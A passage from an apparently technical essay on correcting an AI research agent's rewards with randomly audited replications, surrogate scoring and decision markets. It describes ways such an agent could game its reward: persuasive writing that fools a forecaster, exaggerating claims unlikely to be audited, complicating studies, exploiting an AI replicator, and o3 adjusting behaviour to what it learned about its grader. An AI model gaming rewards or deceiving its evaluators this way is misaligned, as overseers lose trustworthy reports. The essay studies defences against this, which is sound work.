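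The same sensitivity might sometimes help. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An agent that expected real replications to determine its reward might likewise report its results more carefully, but perhaps only for claims it expected someone to test.

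## Replicating a random sample to correct the forecasts

Developers can replicate a random sample of an agent's claims and use the results to correct its rewards, since they can't replicate everything it reports. A similar method gives forecasters a reason to be honest about claims that may never be tested.

### Paying forecasters for untested claims

Suppose organizers replicate each claim with probability q. They pay a forecaster nothing for an untested claim, and S/q for a tested one. S is a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the highest average score by giving an honest probability. One example is 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The expected payment is

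q × S/q = S

The forecaster's expected payment equals what they would earn if the organizers tested every claim. Suppose the organizers test each claim with probability q = 0.05, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to a claim that replicates, for a score of 0.96. The forecaster receives 0.96/0.05 = 19.2 if the organizers test the claim and nothing if they don't, so the expected payment is 0.96.

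If q is the same for every claim, forecasters have a reason to be honest even without the division by q, but the expected payment may be too small to be worth their effort. The division is necessary when forecasts influence which claims the organizers test. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to apply it to a market. Traders don't need to know q, as long as they trust that every claim might be tested. However, the result assumes that traders care only about their average payment, and many people would prefer a certain dollar to a 5% chance of $20.

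Replication Markets, one of SCORE's two forecasting teams, had to pay for forecasts of 3,000 claims, most of which nobody would test. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) told forecasters that an independent team would choose the claims for testing at random. According to Gordon, the forecasting team would not know which claims were chosen. Shares in an untested claim paid nothing, whichever side a trader had taken.

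To keep the incentive strong, the organizers set aside about $900 for each claim they expected to resolve. A round of 300 claims, of which they expected ten to resolve, therefore had a prize pool of about $9,000, or $30 per claim. Traders would share the pool in proportion to the points they earned. They lost any points they hadn't invested when the market closed, so they had no reason to save them.

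### Grading forecasters against each other

Traders had to wait a year or more for this money, and *Replication Markets* warns that such delays can discourage people from taking part. The team therefore reserved about a third of its prize money for surveys and paid it out monthly. For each batch of ten claims, the four best forecasters received $80, $40, $20 and $20.

No replication results existed yet, so the team ranked forecasters with a surrogate scoring rule. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, developed this method for questions whose answers may never be known. It replaces the missing outcome with a surrogate z, which is another forecaster's answer converted to 1 (will replicate) or 0 (won't). The surrogate is often wrong, but the rule allows for that. Let e₁ be the chance that z is 0 for a claim that would replicate, and e₀ the chance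 that z is 1 for a claim that wouldn't. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the proper scores that a forecast p would earn for each outcome, the surrogate score is

[(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if z = 1

[(1 − e₁) × S(p, 0) − e₀ × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if z = 0

Suppose e₁ is 0.2, e₀ is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.8. The ordinary score would be 0.96 if the claim replicated and 0.36 if it failed. The surrogate score is 1.20 when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0. For a claim that would replicate, z equals 1 with probability 1 − e₁ = 0.8, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × 1.20 = 0.96. For a claim that would fail, z equals 1 with probability e₀ = 0.3, so the average is 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36. On average, the forecaster gets the same score as if the organizers knew the outcome.

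The organizers can estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree. If 60% of claims would replicate and every forecaster had the error rates above, 60% of the answers would be "yes". Two randomly chosen forecasters would both say "yes" 42% of the time, and three would all say "yes" 32% of the time. If the forecasters were only guessing, those figures would be 36% and 22%. Liu and Chen prove that the organizers can work out the base rate and both error rates from the three rates of "yes" answers, provided they also know whether more than half of the claims would replicate.

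The proof assumes that there are many claims and many forecasters, and that each forecaster has the same error rates on every claim. It also assumes that the base rate isn't exactly one half, which is awkward for SCORE, where about half of the claims replicated. Liu and Chen suggest adding questions with known answers to move the base rate away from one half.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes forecasters make their mistakes independently. If an agent's polished writing convinces nearly everyone that a false claim would replicate, the surrogate will almost always be 1. With the same error rates as before, a skeptic who answers 0.2 receives 0.12, while someone who answers 0.8 receives 1.20. If the organizers could score them on the real outcome, the skeptic would earn 0.96 and the other forecaster 0.36. Under surrogate scoring, forecasters would therefore lose reward for noticing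 that the agent was exploiting the others.

When mistakes are more varied, the method seems to work well. Liu and Chen found that surrogate scores came close to people's real average Brier scores in a large forecasting competition. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such scores to give better forecasters more weight, which improved the combined forecasts across 14 datasets. The Replication Markets team found a strong correlation between its surrogate-weighted survey forecasts and its market prices. This is weaker evidence, because many of the same people supplied both and could have made the same mistakes each time.

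### Letting prices choose the replications

Decision markets, in which prices help determine which claims get replicated, are easy to manipulate unless the choice is partly random.

Suppose the organizers replicate only the claim with the higher price and cancel all trades on the other. Claim A is at 0.80 and claim B is at 0.50, but one trader knows that B has a 0.75 chance of replicating. If the trader moves B to 0.75, the organizers still replicate A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead overstates the chance and moves B to 0.81, the organizers replicate B, and the trader can expect to gain about 12 tokens under the logarithmic rule with b at 100.

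Now suppose the organizers replicate the higher-priced claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and divide gains and losses by those probabilities. The honest price of 0.75 now has the higher expected gain, 13.1 tokens compared with 12.0 for a price of 0.81. This works only if every claim has some chance of being selected, because the organizers can't divide by a probability of zero.

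*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that random selection sometimes forces decision makers to choose an option they expect to be worse. This would hurt a company choosing between advertising campaigns, but it matters much less here because even a randomly chosen replication provides useful information.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested this approach on 41 experiments published in one journal. After 162 researchers had traded for two weeks, the team replicated the 12 claims with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. A correct share paid one token for a claim in the top or bottom group and 17/2 = 8.5 tokens for either of the two random claims, to make up for the 15 claims that paid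 nothing.

| Group | Average price | Replicated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12 | 0.87 | 10 (83%) | 52–98% |
| Bottom 12 | 0.30 | 4 (33%) | 10–65% |

Neither of the two randomly chosen claims replicated. The prices contained some information, but their correlation with the outcomes was only 0.51. Holzmeister and colleagues had expected about 0.67, partly because they had chosen the claims with the most extreme prices. The correlation was 0.48 for a simple survey of the same people and −0.40 for the original p-values. The experiment shows that a decision market is practical, but not that it is worth the extra effort. Only two claims from the middle group were replicated, which is too few to show whether middling prices were accurate.

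### Correcting the agent's reward

Random replications can correct an agent's reward in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability f of replicating. Developers audit the claim with probability q, and the result y is 1 or 0. They then set the reward as follows:

- f if they don't audit the claim
- f + (y − f)/q if they do

The expected reward is

(1 − q) × f + q × [f + (y − f)/q] = f + (y − f) = y

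The forecast cancels out, so the average reward equals the replication result even if the forecast was badly wrong. Survey statisticians use the same idea and call it a difference estimator.

A poor forecast does make the reward noisier. The correction is (y − f)/q with probability q and zero otherwise, so its average square is (y − f)²/q. Subtracting the square of its average, (y − f)², gives the variance:

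(y − f)² × (1 − q)/q

Here are some rewards when q is 0.1:

| Forecast | Result | Reward without audit | Reward with audit | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −8.1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −2.7 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.09 |

Suppose an agent learns to write so persuasively that a false claim gets a forecast of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Its reward rises by 0.4 in the nine cases out of ten without an audit and falls by 3.6 in the tenth. The average change is zero, so training doesn't favor persuasive writing. Developers don't need to know whether the agent is using a trick, or which one.

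The problem is that the corrections add noise. Averaged over many claims, the variance they add is the forecaster's Brier score times (1 − q)/q. Human prediction markets have a Brier score of about 0.19, which gives a variance of 1.7 when q is 0.1. A constant forecast of 0.5 gives 2.25, so the market forecasts remove only about a quarter of the noise.

This limits how many replications the corrected reward can save. Suppose developers want to reliably detect the difference between the two study designs whose claims replicate 50% and 60% of the time. If they replicated everything, they would need nearly 400 studies of each design. With the corrected reward and a Brier score of 0.19, they would need about 3,000 studies of each design, including about 300 replications. That is about a fifth fewer replications but almost eight times as many studies. A smaller q would barely help, because fewer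 audits make each correction larger. Halving the number of replications would require a Brier score below 0.125, much better than any result from SCORE or the Predicting Replicability Challenge.

Developers can reduce the noise by using each audit's result to correct the forecasts for similar claims, as World Model RL and LM2LM do in different ways. Suppose 40 audits show that claims with very detailed write-ups replicate 20 percentage points less often than forecast. Developers could subtract 0.2 from the forecast for every such claim, audited or not. Each audit would improve many rewards, but the average reward would no longer be guaranteed to equal the real outcome. An agent could still exploit errors that the developers' categories don't capture.

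### Where the correction breaks down

Large negative rewards can destabilize training, so developers often limit them. A limit would restore some of the reward for fooling the forecaster. If the lowest possible reward is −1, a false claim with a forecast of 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71. With a limit of −6, as in LM2LM, the average would be 0.21.

The usual version of group-relative training causes a similar problem because it divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an agent makes eight false claims, of which four fool the forecaster and get 0.9 and the other four get 0.3. With q at 0.1, developers have a 43% chance of auditing none of them, in which case the four deceptive attempts get a credit of +1 each. If developers audit only one deceptive attempt, its reward of −8.1 makes the standard deviation almost ten times as large,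 so the four deceptive attempts have an average credit of only −0.29. Training still rewards deception on average, so developers would need to leave out this division.

The agent must also be unable to predict which claims will be audited. If developers replicate only cheap online studies, an agent could report honestly on those and exaggerate everywhere else. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behavior according to what it had read about its grader, so an agent might well learn such a pattern. Developers can guard against this by choosing the claims to replicate at random after the agent has submitted its work.

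Some audits will also fail to produce a result. SCORE's teams finished replications for only 83% of the papers they started. If developers divide by the planned q but lose 17% of the results, they correct only 83% of the error on average. A false claim with a forecast of 0.9 would then earn about 0.15 instead of zero. Developers could instead divide by the share of papers whose replications are finished, but this works only if the unfinished replications are a random subset. Replications of complicated studies are probably harder to finish, which would give the agent a reason to make its studies complicated.

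Even a perfect correction would reward the agent according to the replication result, which can differ from whether the claim is true. True claims about small effects would still often fail to replicate, and a replication could repeat a flaw in the original study.

The delay in getting replication results may be the hardest problem. Correcting a reward later doesn't undo its effect on training, because each update builds on the previous ones. By the time a replication shows that a claim was false, the agent may have had hundreds of updates based on uncorrected forecasts. It may also have stopped making that kind of claim, so a penalty would teach it little about its current behavior. Late results would probably be more useful for improving the forecaster, which can apply what it learns to new claims, than for correcting the agent.

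### Which claims to audit

Random audits waste some effort on claims that hardly affect training. LM2LM did best when its developers tested the agent's highest-rated proposals, and replications should also work best on the claims the forecaster rates highest, because developers want to find out quickly if it has given a high probability to a false claim.

However, if the developers audited only the highest-rated claims, they would never discover good claims that the forecaster underrates, and an agent could avoid audits by aiming for forecasts just below the cutoff.

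Auditing the claims with the highest forecasts and a random sample of the rest works better than choosing every audit at random. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 claims and the developers can run 100 audits. The agent has learned a trick that gives 50 false claims the highest forecasts in the batch. If the developers choose all 100 audits at random, they can expect to audit only five of these claims. If they audit the top 50 and choose 50 others at random, they will audit all of them. Each of the remaining 950 claims then has a 50/950 chance of being audited, so the developers multiply the correction from each random audit by 19. Holzmeister and colleagues used the same principle in their decision market.

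The other 950 rewards become noisier. The factor (1 − q)/q rises from 9 to 18 for those claims, so the variance from their corrections doubles. The tradeoff seems worthwhile early in training, when a new trick can spread quickly.

Another possibility, which Holzmeister and colleagues suggest, is to replicate the claims with forecasts near 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. That would suit a well-calibrated forecaster, but it would be a poor way to catch an agent that fools the forecaster, because the agent's false claims would have forecasts well above 0.5.

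### What the audits cost

If a training run has 10,000 attempts and the developers audit one in ten, they would need 1,000 replications, about six times the number of papers that SCORE managed to replicate.

Even online experiments, which are among the easiest studies to repeat, would be expensive to replicate at this scale. Holzmeister and colleagues used an average of 1,018 participants per replication, 3.5 times as many as in the original studies, and paid each at least $1. At that rate, 1,000 replications would cost more than $1 million in participant payments, before fees and researchers' salaries. A well-funded AI company could afford this. Time is a bigger obstacle. Five teams took about 21 months to finish 26 replications. At that pace, 1,000 would take more than 60 years, so developers would need many more teams or much faster methods.

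AI systems could speed up some of this work. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 39 claims from SCORE, of which 20 had met the criteria for a successful replication. An AI agent had to plan an analysis, run it on new data and decide whether the claim had replicated. The agent reached the same verdict as the human team 77% of the time with GPT-5 and 62% with GPT-4o. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched the human team 51% of the time.

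The benchmark gave the agents the data that the human teams had used, so they did not have to collect it themselves. In a separate test on 19 studies with replication data available online, GPT-5 found at least one of the right sources for 63% of the studies but all of them for only 16%. Its agreement with the human verdicts also fell when it had to write the analysis code itself. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better. The 77% is also uncertain because it is based on only 39 claims, and its 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 87%.

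Checking the original data is much cheaper. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write its own code to test the claims of 180 SCORE studies, in most cases using the original data. They ran each analysis five times and limited each run to $5, so a study cost at most $25. The model produced a usable effect size for 169 studies and agreed with the original conclusion for 80% of them. Its estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect for 24%.

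Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts on 82 of the studies. The model reached the original conclusion for 95% of them and the humans for 83%. The human analysts were free to choose quite different methods, so this gap doesn't mean that the model was more accurate. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but at only 0.11 with the human analysts' average estimates. Such a checker may follow the original researchers' approach too readily.

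Developers could reanalyze all 10,000 claims at $25 each, for a total of no more than $250,000. That would be a good way to enforce a reproducibility requirement, but it can't replace audits. Holtdirk and colleagues stress that reanalysis doesn't test whether a finding holds in new data.

### When the replicator is also an AI

For online experiments, an AI system like the one Wehr and colleagues built could run the whole replication. Developers might then get results in days instead of a year, which would remove much of the problem with delay.

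The research agent could then learn to exploit the replicator. It might supply materials with a flaw that produces the same false result in any sample, or analysis code with an error that the replicator tends to copy. If both systems use the same model, they may also miss the same errors. Holtdirk and colleagues similarly warn that authors could learn to write papers that pass automated checks without improving the research. Developers could allow for the replicator's known error rates, as surrogate scoring does for forecasters, but those rates would change as the agent learned to fool it.

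Human-run replications could correct the AI replicator in the same way that audits correct the forecaster. Suppose the AI system replicates 20% of an agent's claims and people independently replicate 5% of those, which is 1% of the total. For 10,000 claims, that means 2,000 AI replications and 100 human ones. If z is the AI replicator's verdict and y is the human result, the reward is

- f for a claim that nobody replicates
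- f + (z − f)/0.2 for a claim that only the AI system replicates
- f + (z − f)/0.2 + (y − z)/0.01 for a claim that both replicate

The average reward is again y, so the agent gains nothing on average by fooling the forecaster or the AI replicator. But the final correction is 100 points whenever the two replicators disagree. If they agree 77% of the time, as in ReplicatorBench, this correction alone has a variance of about 23, far more than the 1.7 from auditing one claim in ten with human replications. If they agree 99% of the time, its variance falls to about 1.
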